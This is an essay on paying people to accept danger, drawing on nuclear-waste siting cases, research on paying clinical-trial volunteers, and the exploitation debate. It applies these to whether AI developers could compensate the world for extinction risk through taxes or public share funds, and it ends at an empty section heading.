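In 1993 Switzerland was considering burying low- and medium-level radioactive waste near Wolfenschiessen, an Alpine village of about 2,000 people. The economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed 305 residents and published the results in *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997). When interviewers asked whether they would accept the repository, 50.8% said yes. The interviewers then asked the same people whether they would accept it if parliament also paid each resident a yearly sum, which was $2,175, $4,350 or $6,525 depending on the respondent. Support fell to 24.6%.

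The size of the offer made almost no difference. Interviewers raised the offer for everyone who refused, up to $8,700 a year, more than a typical household earned in a month, but only one person changed their mind. In a second survey, of 206 people, support fell from 41.0% to 27.4%, according to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013).

Frey and Oberholzer-Gee thought the money had weakened people's sense of civic duty, an effect economists call crowding out. Switzerland had to put its existing waste somewhere, so a resident could see accepting it as doing her share for the country. Once parliament offered to pay, she might see it as a sale on bad terms.

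Simora, Frondel and Vance (2018), in *Does Financial Compensation Increase the Acceptance of Power Lines?*, set out a version of Frey and Oberholzer-Gee's model. A resident chooses a level of support *s* to maximize

*p*(*s*) × (*b* − *e* + *r*) + *m*(*s*, *r*) − *c*(*s*)

where *p* is the chance that the project goes ahead, *b* its benefit to her, *e* the harm it does her and *r* the payment. The satisfaction she gets from doing her duty is *m*, and *c* is the cost of her effort. Suppose an hour of campaigning for the project raises its chances by one percentage point. An extra $1,000 of payment then makes that hour worth $10 more to her. If the same $1,000 takes $15 off the satisfaction she gets from the hour, she will campaign less.

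Residents may also have taken the money as a sign of danger. At a value of a statistical life of $10 million, $2,175 a year would compensate someone for about a 1-in-4,600 yearly chance of death, more than five times the risk in an average American job. Someone who had thought the repository was harmless might suspect that the government knew otherwise. When Frey and Oberholzer-Gee asked, only about 6% of people saw a link between the size of the payment and the risk. That is some evidence against this explanation, though people don't always know why they changed their minds. Others may have thought the offer was a bribe and refused on principle, which would explain why raising it achieved so little.

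The survey had no comparison group that was asked the question twice without any mention of money, so some people may have changed their answer just because an interviewer asked them to think again. The real vote in 1994 also went differently, with Wolfenschiessen's voters backing the repository even though the developer had by then offered the village yearly payments. The voters of the surrounding canton, Nidwalden, rejected it in 1995 and again in 2002.

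### A larger test with power lines

Simora and colleagues avoided the problem of asking people twice by randomly dividing almost 7,000 German households into three groups. They asked all the households how they would vote on new overhead power lines in their neighborhood. They told the first group nothing about money. They told the second that their community would receive €100, €250 or €500 a year per household, which the community would by law have to spend on nature and landscape conservation. They told the third that each household would receive one of those sums itself.

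| Offer | Would vote for the power lines |
|---|---|
| No money | 66.8% |
| Money for the community | 65.5% |
| €100 for each household | 62.0% |
| €250 for each household | 61.4% |
| €500 for each household | 64.4% |

Payments to households lowered support by about four percentage points, compared with 26 in Wolfenschiessen. Payments to the community made no significant difference. When Simora and colleagues left out people in cities, who are unlikely to get a new power line nearby, none of the payments had a significant effect. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that payments reduce support among people who would have to live with a project. There was also no sign that payments of up to €500 increased it.

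### Nevada

In 1987 Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only site it would consider for America's most dangerous nuclear waste. It offered the state $10 million a year, rising to $20 million once waste arrived, if Nevada gave up its right to object. Nevada never took the money. When its governor vetoed the site in 2002, Congress overruled him.

Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues (1990), in *Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada*, asked 1,001 people in the state about yearly rebates of $1,000, $3,000 or $5,000 for 20 years, and found that the offers didn't significantly reduce opposition. Their answers depended more on how serious they thought the risk was for future generations and whether they trusted the Department of Energy to run the site safely. Almost 40 years after Congress picked Yucca Mountain, the site is unfinished and abandoned,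 according to Patteson (2026), in *Why Trump is now looking beyond Yucca Mountain for storing nuclear waste*.

### Towns that agreed

In October 2026, Finland's government granted the world's first operating license for a used nuclear fuel repository (World Nuclear News, *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository*, 2026). The operator still has to pass a final inspection before it can bury anything. The repository is in Eurajoki, which already had a nuclear power plant. Finnish law gave the municipal council a veto.

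*Compensation as Means for Local Acceptance* (Kojo, 2008) reconstructed the negotiations between Eurajoki and the waste company, Posiva, from minutes that a 2006 court ruling opened to researchers. Eurajoki had formally opposed a repository until 1994. In 1999 Posiva agreed to lease an old mansion from the municipality and to lend the municipality €6.9 million for a new home for the elderly. The municipality repaid the loan out of the rent. It also expected up to €1.8 million a year in property tax from the repository, or about €300 per resident. In January 2000 the council approved the repository by 20 votes to 7.

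Kojo thinks these negotiations were very important in winning local acceptance, but Eurajoki had a weak bargaining position. In the late 1980s about a third of its tax revenue came from the power company, TVO. Just before the vote, the municipality learned that it would have to repay TVO €1.19 million of property tax, and it insisted on agreeing compensation for this before voting. Councillors had also come to believe that a neighboring municipality might host the repository a few hundred meters away and collect the tax instead. The council's draft request to the government for a higher tax rate mentioned the added safety risk, but the council removed this after the companies commented.

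Sweden did more to help its towns judge the danger for themselves. *Role of the host communities in final disposal of spent nuclear fuel* (Kari, Kojo and Lehtonen, 2021) describes how protests forced the waste company, SKB, to stop test drilling in 1985. In 1992 SKB wrote to every municipality asking for volunteers. Two volunteers, Storuman and Malå, voted no in referendums, and SKB left. It then turned to places that already had nuclear facilities.

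The Swedish municipalities of Östhammar and Oskarshamn competed to host a nuclear waste repository, and both said they would reject it unless the loser was compensated too. In 2009 they agreed on a program of investments worth €160 million to €216 million, with 75% for the loser. Östhammar won the repository and got the smaller share, roughly €2,000 per resident. The payment can't have been much of a bribe, since the town would have received three times as much by losing.

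Östhammar also had a veto and money from the national nuclear waste fund to hire its own experts. It demanded unlimited access to SKB's results, and some of its representatives took courses in chemistry and environmental ethics. In October 2020, after 25 years of this work, its council approved the repository by 38 votes to 7. Eurajoki's council checked much less itself and relied on the national regulator, in which Finns have unusually high trust.

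Canada's nuclear waste organization promised to build only where both the local municipality and First Nation agreed. It offered Ignace, a town of about 1,200 people in Ontario, C$170 million over 80 years, or about C$1,800 per resident each year. In 2024, 77% of participants in a local poll said yes. The Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation also agreed to go ahead. South Bruce, a rival site, was offered C$418 million over 138 years, or about C$500 per resident each year, and 51% voted yes. The higher payment per resident may have increased support in Ignace, but two towns can't show that because they differ in many other ways. *The push to clear nuclear power's waste-disposal hurdle* (Owens, 2026) reports that the technical problems of burying waste are mostly solved, and the hard part is finding politically acceptable sites.

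Japan has used money most openly. Since 1974 it has taxed electricity to pay grants to towns near power plants. Towns have spent this money on roads, schools and public halls, and they can come to depend on it. In 1991 the council of Futaba, one of the two towns that hosted the Fukushima Daiichi plant, asked for two more reactors.

A Japanese town can receive up to ¥2 billion for letting officials study maps and records of its geology to see whether it could host nuclear waste, and up to ¥7 billion more if it allows drilling. Suttsu, a fishing town of about 2,900 people, accepted the first study in 2020. The payment was worth up to about $6,500 per resident at the exchange rate of the time. The following year, voters re-elected the mayor who had applied, by 1,135 votes to 900. The mayor of another town, Toyo, applied in 2007 despite strong local opposition. He lost an election that year,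 and his successor withdrew the application.

### What made the difference

Every town that agreed had the right to refuse. Storuman and Malå had the same right and used it, but people may still be more willing to consider an offer they can turn down. Nevada, by contrast, had to give up its right to object before it could collect any money.

Trust seems to matter at least as much. Kunreuther and colleagues found this in Nevada, and Kojo concludes that Eurajoki could discuss compensation only because local supporters already believed the repository would be safe. Residents who fear a leak may see any payment as an attempt to buy their silence. However, people in Eurajoki and Östhammar had lived beside reactors for years, and many knew people who worked there. This may explain some of the trust and much of the acceptance.

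The form of payment probably matters too. The successful towns got loans, tax revenue or investment rather than checks for each resident, which fits the German finding that money for households did worse than money for the community. The White House has recently tried offering states new industry. *5 states offer to accept nuclear waste in exchange for help* (Daly and McDermott, 2026) reports that Tennessee, Louisiana, Oklahoma, Utah and Idaho have agreed to take nuclear waste in return for federal help developing nuclear energy and creating thousands of jobs. This is weakening political resistance to the waste, according to *Why some Republicans want to bring nuclear waste home* (Portuondo, 2026), but governors made these deals, and it is too early to know what residents will accept.

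West Virginia's governor had made an offer too. When a newspaper revealed that it included a site near Harpers Ferry, he called the report "fake news", but he withdrew the state days later after an intense backlash, according to nuclear-news' *State officials offered to store nuclear waste. Then residents found out* (2026). The successful towns of Eurajoki, Östhammar and Ignace all knew what they would get before they gave final approval, so cases like West Virginia's don't show that money should come up only after a community has consented. West Virginia's officials failed to ask residents whether they wanted to negotiate at all.

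### Which conditions AI could meet

An AI developer couldn't offer a local veto. When Malå refused the repository, SKB went elsewhere and Malå avoided the danger. If Kenya refused a developer's money, a farmer there would face the same risk of extinction as before, with nowhere to move to. The councillors in Eurajoki had a milder version of this problem, since they thought refusing might only put the repository a few hundred meters away. Countries where developers work could stop them, which would protect everyone, but most people at risk live in countries without a leading AI company.

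Trust would be easier to build, though it might take decades. Developers could pay into a fund that other countries could use to hire their own experts, as Swedish municipalities did. Those experts would need the access that Östhammar demanded. When METR first reviewed Anthropic's risk report, it relied on the company's account, and Anthropic could have stopped METR from publishing. A distant government would have little reason to accept money based on a review like that.

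Developers could also pay for clinics or schools instead of sending checks. But it isn't clear that money would crowd out much civic duty in the case of AI risk. The Swiss had already produced their waste and shared a responsibility to deal with it. Hardly anyone thinks a Kenyan farmer has a duty to let a company in San Francisco endanger him, so he has less goodwill to lose. The offer might still insult or alarm him. If a developer offered him $2,300 for a 1% chance of extinction, alarm would be a reasonable response, because he would have learned of a real danger.

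A fall in support would be a reason not to pay people if the money was meant to win their agreement, but not if it was meant to compensate them for a danger they would face anyway.

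## Paying poorer people to accept danger

Suppose a drug company needs healthy people for a two-week trial of a medicine that might damage the liver. A woman's landlord, who owns shares in the company, threatens to evict her unless she enrolls. This is coercion, because he threatens to make her worse off and leaves her no reasonable alternative. Her brother sees an advertisement offering $10,000 and is so excited that he enrolls without reading the page about liver damage. If he had read it calmly, he would have declined. This is undue inducement, because the offer is so attractive that it distorts his judgment of the risk. Their neighbor has been out of work for a year. The company offers her only $100 because it knows that nobody else will offer her anything, and she accepts after reading every page. She is glad of the money, but the company has exploited her by taking unfair advantage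 of her poor alternatives.

The test of coercion comes from the philosopher Alan Wertheimer, as Grimwade and colleagues (2020) explain in *Payment in challenge studies*. By that test, an offer of money alone isn't coercive, because anyone who declines it is no worse off than before. Undue inducement and exploitation are harder to guard against together, because a committee would cut the brother's $10,000 to prevent undue inducement but raise the neighbor's $100 to prevent exploitation.

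### Whether larger payments cloud judgment

Scott Halpern and his colleagues looked for undue inducement in two real clinical trials between 2017 and 2019. One trial compared ways to quit smoking, and the other tested a program to get hospital patients walking. The researchers randomly offered each patient no money, a smaller payment or a larger one for taking part. The table shows how many agreed.

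| Trial | No money | Smaller payment | Larger payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking (654 people) | 21.8% | 35.9% ($200) | 47.1% ($500) |
| Walking (642 people) | 45.4% | 48.1% ($100) | 43.0% ($300) |

People who think a trial is risky should be less willing to join it. If money made them less attentive to risk, this reluctance would weaken as the payment rose. Halpern's team asked patients to rate the risk on a ten-point scale and found no evidence in either trial that higher payments weakened their reluctance. Larger payments also didn't sway poorer patients more than richer ones, and had no significant effect on how long people spent on the risk sections of the consent form.

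These results are reassuring about modest payments for modest risks, but few people would be frightened of a walking program, and $500 rarely changes anyone's life. In the walking trial, payment didn't increase enrollment, so there was little chance that it led people to join for bad reasons. Critics quoted by MDedge also pointed out that bioethicists disagree about what undue inducement is, so Halpern's definition may have missed some of their concerns. Halpern replied that a little data is worth more than a lot of conjecture.

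Benson, Patel and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same data in *Financial incentives to address representativeness in randomized clinical trials* and found smaller gaps in enrollment between Black and White patients when researchers offered money. This is good for medicine, because trial participants should resemble the patients doctors will treat. The same effect would be less welcome in a study that exposed healthy people to danger and offered them only money in return.

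Large payments can also make people more careful. *Informative inducement* (Cryder, London and colleagues, 2010) reports three experiments in which higher pay made people more willing to join a study, but also made them think it was riskier and spend longer reading about the risks. Conversely, people seem to assume that a low-paying study is safe, as George Loewenstein, one of the researchers, noted in WashU's *Human guinea pigs link pay and risk levels*.

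But people sometimes accept a danger they have noticed. In interviews for *Picking and Choosing Among Phase I Trials*, one volunteer said that an offer of $10,000 would make him wonder why the researchers were paying so much. A woman reasoned the same way about a $4,000 study of a drug that could cause cancer and strokes, but she joined it anyway.

In *An experimental test of whether financial incentives constitute undue inducement in decision-making*, Ambuehl (2024) offered American students either $3 or $30 to eat whole insects. The students could first watch a video on reasons to eat insects or one on reasons not to. Of those offered $3, 81.2% chose the encouraging video, compared with 88.7% of those offered $30. The larger offer had biased their search for information, as people who worry about undue inducement would expect.

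Ambuehl then made the students look at, touch and smell the insects, and asked for the lowest price at which they would eat them. Someone who had agreed to $30 but now wanted $45 had made a $15 mistake. About a fifth of choices were mistakes at $3 and slightly under a tenth at $30, because the higher payment was more likely to be enough even if the insects were worse than expected. When Ambuehl allowed for the possibility that the offers had influenced the prices students named, higher pay increased both gains and losses. But no matter how heavily he weighted the losses, he found no case for allowing the deal at $3 and banning it at $30.

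A sensible person might also prefer the encouraging video when the pay is higher, because being talked out of a good deal would cost them more at $30 than at $3. In a second experiment, people chose whether to risk losing €100 in return for €20 to €80. They often chose badly, but higher pay had little effect on how badly they chose.

Neither experiment put anyone's life at risk. Higher pay may also change who takes part. In an experiment by Ambuehl, Ockenfels and Stewart, reported in *Who Opts In*, it attracted more of the people who find it hard to learn about the risks. A study that pays more could therefore end up with participants who understand it less well, even if the payment doesn't impair anyone's judgment.

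### Paying people to be infected

In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers with a disease such as malaria, often to test a vaccine. Research guidelines generally allow payment for time and inconvenience but not for risk. Grimwade and colleagues want payment for risk to be allowed. They found that members of the public supported paying volunteers in advance in proportion to the risk and compensating anyone who suffered lasting harm. This resembles the bridge painter's mix of hazard pay and insurance. *An Ethical Analysis of Public Attitudes towards Controlled Human Infection Studies* reports that 67% of 612 people surveyed in Singapore favored basing pay on unskilled wages and adding money for risk.

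Jamrozik and Selgelid (2020) note in *Should practice and policy be revised to allow for risk-proportional payment* that payment for risk might be small in the trials that committees now approve. At a value of a statistical life of $10 million, a 1-in-100,000 chance of death would add only $100 to the payment. A 1% chance would add $100,000, but it is hard to imagine a committee approving a trial that dangerous.

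Supporters of higher pay rely on those committees. *Compensation for cures* argues that experts are no better than well-informed volunteers at deciding whether an offer is worth taking. This is persuasive once a committee has ruled out unreasonable risks, because a volunteer carried away by the money still can't join a trial likely to kill her, but no such committee has approved the danger from AI.

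In *The ethical permissibility of financial incentives*, Al, Brehaut and colleagues (2026) agree that money probably doesn't distort people's view of the risks. They worry about a woman who fully understands the trial and doesn't want to join, but can't resist the offer because she needs the money. They also expect large incentives to attract mostly poor people, who would bear more than their share of the burden. They suggest limiting incentives to €100 until there is better evidence.

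A limit protects this woman from a choice she would hate, but doesn't help her pay her rent. Al and colleagues apply the limit only to incentives, which they define as money offered to persuade people to take part. They treat repayment of bus fares and compensation for time separately, because participants can have a claim to that money. If people also have a claim to payment for danger, the €100 limit wouldn't cover that payment.

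Researchers interviewed for *Ethical issues surrounding controlled human infection challenge studies* described a double standard in which high payments were considered acceptable for volunteers in rich countries but not in poor ones. One European scientist suggested adjusting pay to local purchasing power. *Ethical considerations around volunteer payments in a malaria human infection study*, which concerns a trial in Kenya, warns of "ethics dumping", where researchers choose a poor place because people there will take part for very little. A rule that kept payments low to protect Kenyans from undue inducement would make ethics dumping cheaper.

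### How a deal that helps both sides can be wrong

A hiker lost in the desert meets a man who will sell her a bottle of water for $1,000. She would much rather pay than die, so both gain. Most people think he has exploited her, yet few would have blamed him if he had stayed home that day and she had died. Wertheimer asked how a deal that leaves both people better off could be worse than no deal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Exploitation* (2001, since revised) sets out the puzzle and the main replies.

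The seller's share of the gain can't be what makes the sale exploitative. If the hiker values her life at $1 million and pays $1,000, she gains $999,000 and the seller gains less than $1,000, so by that measure she would be exploiting him.

Wertheimer compared the price with what the water would cost, perhaps $2, in a competitive market where neither side was ignorant or under special pressure. The hiker is better off than if she had never met the seller, but $998 worse off than if he had treated her fairly. This explains why the price is unfair, but doesn't quite explain why unfair help is worse than none. One answer is that staying at home is worse than we usually think, at least for someone who knows that a hiker is dying nearby. Another is that the sale isn't wrong. *Exploitation's Grounding Problem* argues that people validly consent to many such deals, which may therefore be permissible.

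Even if the seller acts wrongly, banning the sale could kill the hiker. Limiting the price to $10 might save her $990, if he would still sell. A limit on what poor people may receive for accepting danger would instead cost them money, because they are the sellers.

In the puzzle, the man with the water didn't cause the hiker's thirst. A developer who endangers a farmer in Kenya and then offers him $100 is more like a man who emptied the hiker's bottle the night before. The farmer is better off with the $100 than without it, but he would have been safer if the developer had done nothing.

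### Orchid Island

Between 1982 and 1996, Taiwan shipped nearly 100,000 barrels of nuclear waste to Orchid Island (Lanyu), home of the indigenous Tao people. A Tao elder later said officials had told residents they were building a pineapple cannery, according to the Taipei Times (2019). The state power company promised to remove the waste by the end of 2002. It missed that deadline because it couldn't find another site and a plan to send the waste abroad failed, according to Global Voices' *Taiwan* (2012).

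A government investigation confirmed that two premiers had planned the site in the 1970s without telling the islanders (Chung, *Lanyu's Tao to receive NT$2.55bn in damages*). In November 2019, President Tsai Ing-wen then announced compensation of NT$2.55 billion ($83.6 million), or about $17,000 for each of the island's roughly 5,000 people. Wang, Hou and Lu (2019), in *Orchid Island to get NT$2.55 billion in nuclear waste compensation*, reported that the government was paying for infringing the islanders' rights. The money was therefore closer to a fee for using land without permission than to damages for an illness.

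The Diplomat's *Tao Indigenous Community Demands Removal of Nuclear Waste From Taiwan's Orchid Island* (2019) quotes Capen Nganean, a Tao elder, as saying, "We will not take a penny of the compensation." He said the Tao could catch fish and grow sweet potatoes, and accused President Tsai of trying to buy their support before an election. Another campaigner wanted the government to spend the money on moving the waste. DW later reported that the Tao were split over whether to accept the compensation.

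Capen could rely on fish and sweet potatoes instead of the money, an alternative that a family in debt might not have had. But refusing the money didn't remove any of the waste. The Tao could choose only whether to take compensation for it, so those who accepted weren't agreeing to the storage site.

Poor indigenous communities don't all respond the same way. Villagers from another group, the Paiwan, were willing to store nuclear waste on their land because they hoped the power company's money would bring development.

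### Skull Valley

Leon Bear, chairman of the Skull Valley Band of Goshutes, a Utah tribe with about 125 members, agreed to store up to 44,000 tons of highly radioactive fuel in the desert about 45 miles from Salt Lake City. He signed a lease with Private Fuel Storage, a group of eight power companies. Some members challenged both the deal and Bear's right to lead the tribe. The lease terms were secret even from members, so most of them couldn't have judged whether the payment was fair.

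Utah's government opposed the project, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved it by 3 votes to 1 in 2005, after eight years of debate (*License for tribe's nuclear waste dump approved*). The following year the Interior Department, which could veto leases of tribal land, rejected the plan. It worried that the "temporary" store might become permanent because the repository at Yucca Mountain was far behind schedule. Some Goshutes celebrated, while others regretted the lost income (Grist, *Interior Department blocks interim nuke-waste site in Utah*). Xcel, one of the companies in the consortium, had spent $23 million on the plan (MPR News, *Xcel spent $23 million on scuttled nuclear storage plan*, 2006). The consortium eventually asked the commission to cancel its license (Las Vegas Review-Journal, *Plan to keep nuclear waste at Utah Tooele County site dead*).

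If Bear's supporters were right that the lease was a good deal, the veto left the tribe poorer and did nothing about the poverty that made the offer attractive. The philosopher Allen Wood warns that banning exploitation can leave a vulnerable person worse off than the exploitation would, and suggests giving such people resources so they can afford to refuse.

The risk to people outside the reservation was a better justification for the veto. Wertheimer's puzzle concerns deals that harm nobody else, but trains would have carried the fuel through Utah, whose other residents hadn't agreed to the lease. One signature also doesn't show that 125 people agreed, especially when they couldn't read what their chairman had signed.

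### The Summers memo

In December 1991, Lawrence Summers, then chief economist of the World Bank, signed an internal memo suggesting that the bank encourage polluting industries to move to poor countries. *The Lawrence Summers Memo* (Summers, 1991) measures the cost of health-damaging pollution by the earnings people lose through illness and death. Summers concluded that the same harm costs least where wages are lowest, and called the economic logic of dumping toxic waste there "impeccable". He added that the first increases in pollution probably do less harm than later ones, and that people care more about a clean environment as they grow richer. Left Business Observer names Lant Pritchett as the memo's co-author. Mokhiber and Weissman report that Summers apologized after the memo leaked.

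Suppose pollution from a factory kills one worker a year, each with 40 years left to live. If the worker is an American who earns $86,000 a year, the lost earnings are $3.44 million. If the worker is a Kenyan farmer who earns $2,000 a year, the lost earnings are $80,000. Moving the factory to Kenya would therefore appear to save $3.36 million a year, although it would still kill one person a year. Counting only lost earnings would also put the cost of a retired person's death at zero.

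A less crude method would base the cost on the payment people will accept for taking a risk. By the earlier estimate, the farmer's value of a statistical life is $233,000, nearly three times his lost earnings. But that is far below an American's, so the factory would still go to Kenya.

Summers anticipated moral objections and replied, as quoted by Global Policy Forum, that people could use them "against every Bank proposal for liberalisation." He had a point, since factories bring wages as well as pollution. If villagers understand the danger, receive what they ask for and can refuse, outsiders need a strong reason to stop them from accepting. But the memo's calculation, like the Kaldor-Hicks test, doesn't require anyone to pay the villagers or ask for their consent.

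The villagers' price also depends on how poor they are, and someone may have made them poor. If a company burned down the farmer's barn, he would accept less money to have waste on his land, and the memo's logic would then favor sending it to him. The philosopher Hillel Steiner thinks exploitation means gaining more from a deal because of an earlier injustice. Others think taking advantage of poverty can be exploitation whatever caused the poverty.

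A government can legitimately use the lower figure when deciding how to spend its own people's money on their safety. A Kenyan county that valued each life at $10 million when it built roads might spend so much on crash barriers that it had nothing left for clinics. A foreign company that endangers the county's people can't justify the lower figure this way, because it isn't spending their money.

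### Offering the same money to everyone

An AI developer can't move the risk of extinction to a country with low wages, but it would still have to decide whether to pay poor people less. Suppose it offers everyone on Earth $10,000 to accept a 1% chance of extinction. By the earlier estimates, the farmer would accept $2,300, while an American with an average income would want $100,000. Each amount is about 14 months of the person's income, so $10,000 would be enough for people with incomes below about $8,600 a year, probably most people alive. The developer could announce that most of humanity had agreed, even if nearly everyone in rich countries had refused.

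Scaling the payment to income would avoid this, but it would give the American about 43 times as much as the farmer for the same danger. Adjusting for purchasing power, as the European scientist suggested for medical trials, would narrow the gap. If goods in Kenya cost 40% of what they do in the United States, the farmer would get $40,000 when the American got $100,000, and both could buy the same amount.

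If the payment is meant to compensate people, a flat amount seems fairer than one scaled to income, because everyone faces the same chance of death and the money does more for the poor. A flat payment is much worse as a way of measuring consent. A developer could defend sending everyone $10,000, but it couldn't fairly treat cashing the check as consent to the project.

The farmer would face the same danger if he returned the check. The money therefore can't induce him to take a risk he would otherwise have avoided, so the usual worry about undue inducement doesn't apply. It does apply if the developer attaches conditions, such as giving up the right to sue, or offers the money to the farmer's government in exchange for dropping its opposition. A minister whose country could receive more than a year's income for every citizen might overlook good reasons to refuse. We can't infer much about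 such an offer from Halpern's results, which are for payments of up to $500.

The farmer would sensibly accept even $1, because otherwise he would bear the risk for nothing, so his acceptance isn't evidence that the payment is fair. The exposure also meets both conditions of Wertheimer's test for coercion, because the developer makes the farmer worse off than if it had stopped and leaves him no reasonable alternative. The only difference from the landlord's threat is that the farmer will be exposed whatever he says.

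A very small payment could also mislead people. If they assume that low pay means low risk, as Loewenstein suggests, sending everyone the $12 a year from Scott Alexander's calculation might convince them that the danger was trivial. The developer would need to say what probability of extinction it had used to reach that figure and how much higher other people's estimates were.

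## Who would pay, and whether they could

At a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million, a developer that created a 1% chance of extinction would owe the average American $100,000. The United States has about 340 million residents, so the total would be $34 trillion, more than the country produces in a year.

Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion. A year at that pace would bring in $68 billion, or $200 for each American, which is the price of a 1-in-50,000 risk. Paying that amount would take all of the company's revenue and leave none for staff or electricity. The company had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter without making any such payments.

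The worldwide bill depends on how much poor people receive. Paying $100,000 to each of eight billion people would cost $800 trillion, or eight years of world output at roughly $100 trillion a year. If payments are proportional to income, everyone receives about 14 months' income, the farmer in Kenya gets $2,300, and the total is about $116 trillion. At that rate, a year of Anthropic's revenue would cover a risk of about 1 in 170,000.

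If the risk were 10%, as Evan Hubinger forecasts, paying Americans alone would cost at least $340 trillion. But paying everyone in the world for a 1-in-100,000 risk would cost $116 billion, which the leading developers might be able to raise together.

### Why the goods would run out

The bridge painter can spend his hazard pay because people who don't share his risk grow his food and build his house. Extinction risk exposes everyone, so nobody outside the risk could supply the extra goods. If every household on Earth received a check for 14 months' income, the shops would still hold only what those households had produced. If everyone tried to spend the money, prices would rise until the checks bought nothing extra.

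Some people could still gain at other people's expense. Sending everyone $2,300 would cost about $18 trillion, and if rich countries supplied the goods, the farmer would be better off, but Americans would be poorer and still exposed to the risk. The people who owe the payment consume far too little to cover it. If developers' owners and staff consumed 1% of world output and gave up all of it for a year, everyone else could consume about 1% more, which would compensate for a risk of roughly 1 in 12,000.

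One person can borrow against future income because somebody else is saving, but the whole world can't, since nobody outside it has goods to lend. People could consume more for a while if they stopped repairing roads and replacing machines, but they would be paying themselves out of their own savings. Paying everyone in full for a large risk would therefore depend mostly on things AI hasn't produced yet, and only survivors would receive them.

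### Charging for training or use

Sammet and Wale proposed a tax on large training runs to slow progress towards AI that could do most of what people do. The tax would rise with the amount of training data and the number of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers). In their example, the tax on ChatGPT, with 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of text, would be $1 billion, about 200 times what it cost to train. That is $3 for each American, or 12 cents for each person on Earth, so a tax high enough to stop a project can still be far too small to pay everyone the project endangers.

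Sammet and Wale wanted to reduce extinction risk and treated the revenue as a useful by-product. They suggested spending it on a basic income, safety research or help for poorer countries, so nobody would receive it in return for bearing the risk.

Governments could instead tax the use of AI. Developers charge customers by the token, a short piece of text. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes adding a percentage to that charge. Cloud companies that run the models would check the token counts from outside. If that failed, they would apply a standard rate based on average use and, as a last resort, inspect the system from inside. The tax would apply only to final use, so a chatbot that one business sold to another would be exempt.

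A 10% tax on everything Anthropic sells would raise $6.8 billion a year, or $20 for each American, and less if business customers were exempt. Irwin and colleagues want the money to replace taxes that governments will lose if AI takes people's jobs. The tax would fall on the wrong systems if it were meant as a charge for extinction risk. A company's most dangerous model may still be in the laboratory, untaxed because none of its tokens are sold, while the tax on a harmless translation app could be large.

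Developers might also pass the tax on to customers, and Irwin and colleagues say researchers still need to model how much. If the farmer subscribed to a crop-advice app, he could end up funding part of his own compensation. A tax on computing operations would apply to training as well as use. Irwin and colleagues rate it equally easy to audit but more likely to discourage innovation, which someone worried about extinction might see as an advantage.

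### Taking shares

A far larger sum would come from the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a bill that U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on June 18, 2026. It would impose a one-time tax, payable in new shares, on companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to a public fund, leaving its existing owners with half the company. The tax would cover data centers, chips, advanced robots and the largest models. Companies with other businesses would have to split off their AI work. According to a summary of the bill, a company couldn't escape the tax by moving offshore while its managers stayed in the United States.

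Each year, Congress could spend 5% of the fund's value on direct payments to Americans and on services such as health care. Sen. Bernie Sanders' office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that this could give everyone in the country more than $1,000 a year. At the same valuation, all the companies' shares would be worth $14 trillion, or about $41,000 per American. Even taking every share would therefore cover only a 0.4% risk to Americans, and only if the shares kept their value.

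The yearly payments might also be hard to fund. The fund couldn't sell its shares, and Sanders expects the money to come from dividends, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Other shareholders would receive the same dividends, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for the fund to get its $350 billion. Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies aren't profitable, though some chipmakers are very profitable.

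Sanders's bill went to committee the day he introduced it, and BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) showed no further action that summer. Roll Call thought it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats won both houses in November, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, but Sanders would have to reintroduce the bill in the new Congress, and President Trump could veto it. The Congressional Research Service warns in *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) that companies or their shareholders might also challenge the law as unconstitutional.

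Trump has preferred to negotiate for smaller stakes. His administration has taken shares in more than a dozen companies, according to the American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds*. The companies include chipmakers, miners and quantum computing firms. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) reported that the administration often got the shares in exchange for federal money that was originally meant to come without such conditions.

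OpenAI has discussed giving the US government 5% of itself, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026). The stake would be worth about $42.5 billion, or $125 for each American, at the valuation in Stan's *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks as very preliminary in July. Anthropic wasn't discussing a similar gift in June, according to Quartz (2026).

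Scott Santens, who campaigns for a basic income, proposes that every company whose value or revenue exceeds $100 million issue new shares equal to 1.5% of its value each year. A public fund would sell them gradually over the following year and distribute the cash, so the government wouldn't keep any shares. He expects this to raise $1.76 trillion a year, which would give 340 million people about $430 a month each, although he puts the payment at $365.

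People would get this money even if AI later failed, because investors would buy the shares now. But a supermarket chain would pay at the same rate as an AI developer, so the charge would give developers no particular reason to be careful.

The table compares these sums with the $34 trillion that Americans would be owed for a 1% risk. The last column uses the American VSL.

| Source of money | Total | Per American | Per person worldwide | Risk to Americans it would cover |
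|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% token tax on Anthropic's sales, yearly | $6.8 billion | $20 | $0.85 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 5% of OpenAI, once | $42.5 billion | $125 | $5 | 1 in 80,000 |
| All of Anthropic's revenue, yearly | $68 billion | $200 | $8.50 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Payout from Sanders's fund, yearly | $350 billion | $1,030 | $44 | 1 in 9,700 |
| Santens's share sales, yearly | $1.76 trillion | $5,180 | $220 | 1 in 1,900 |

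Hubinger's forecast implies a yearly risk about a hundred times as large as Sanders's payments would cover.

### When a share counts as payment for the danger

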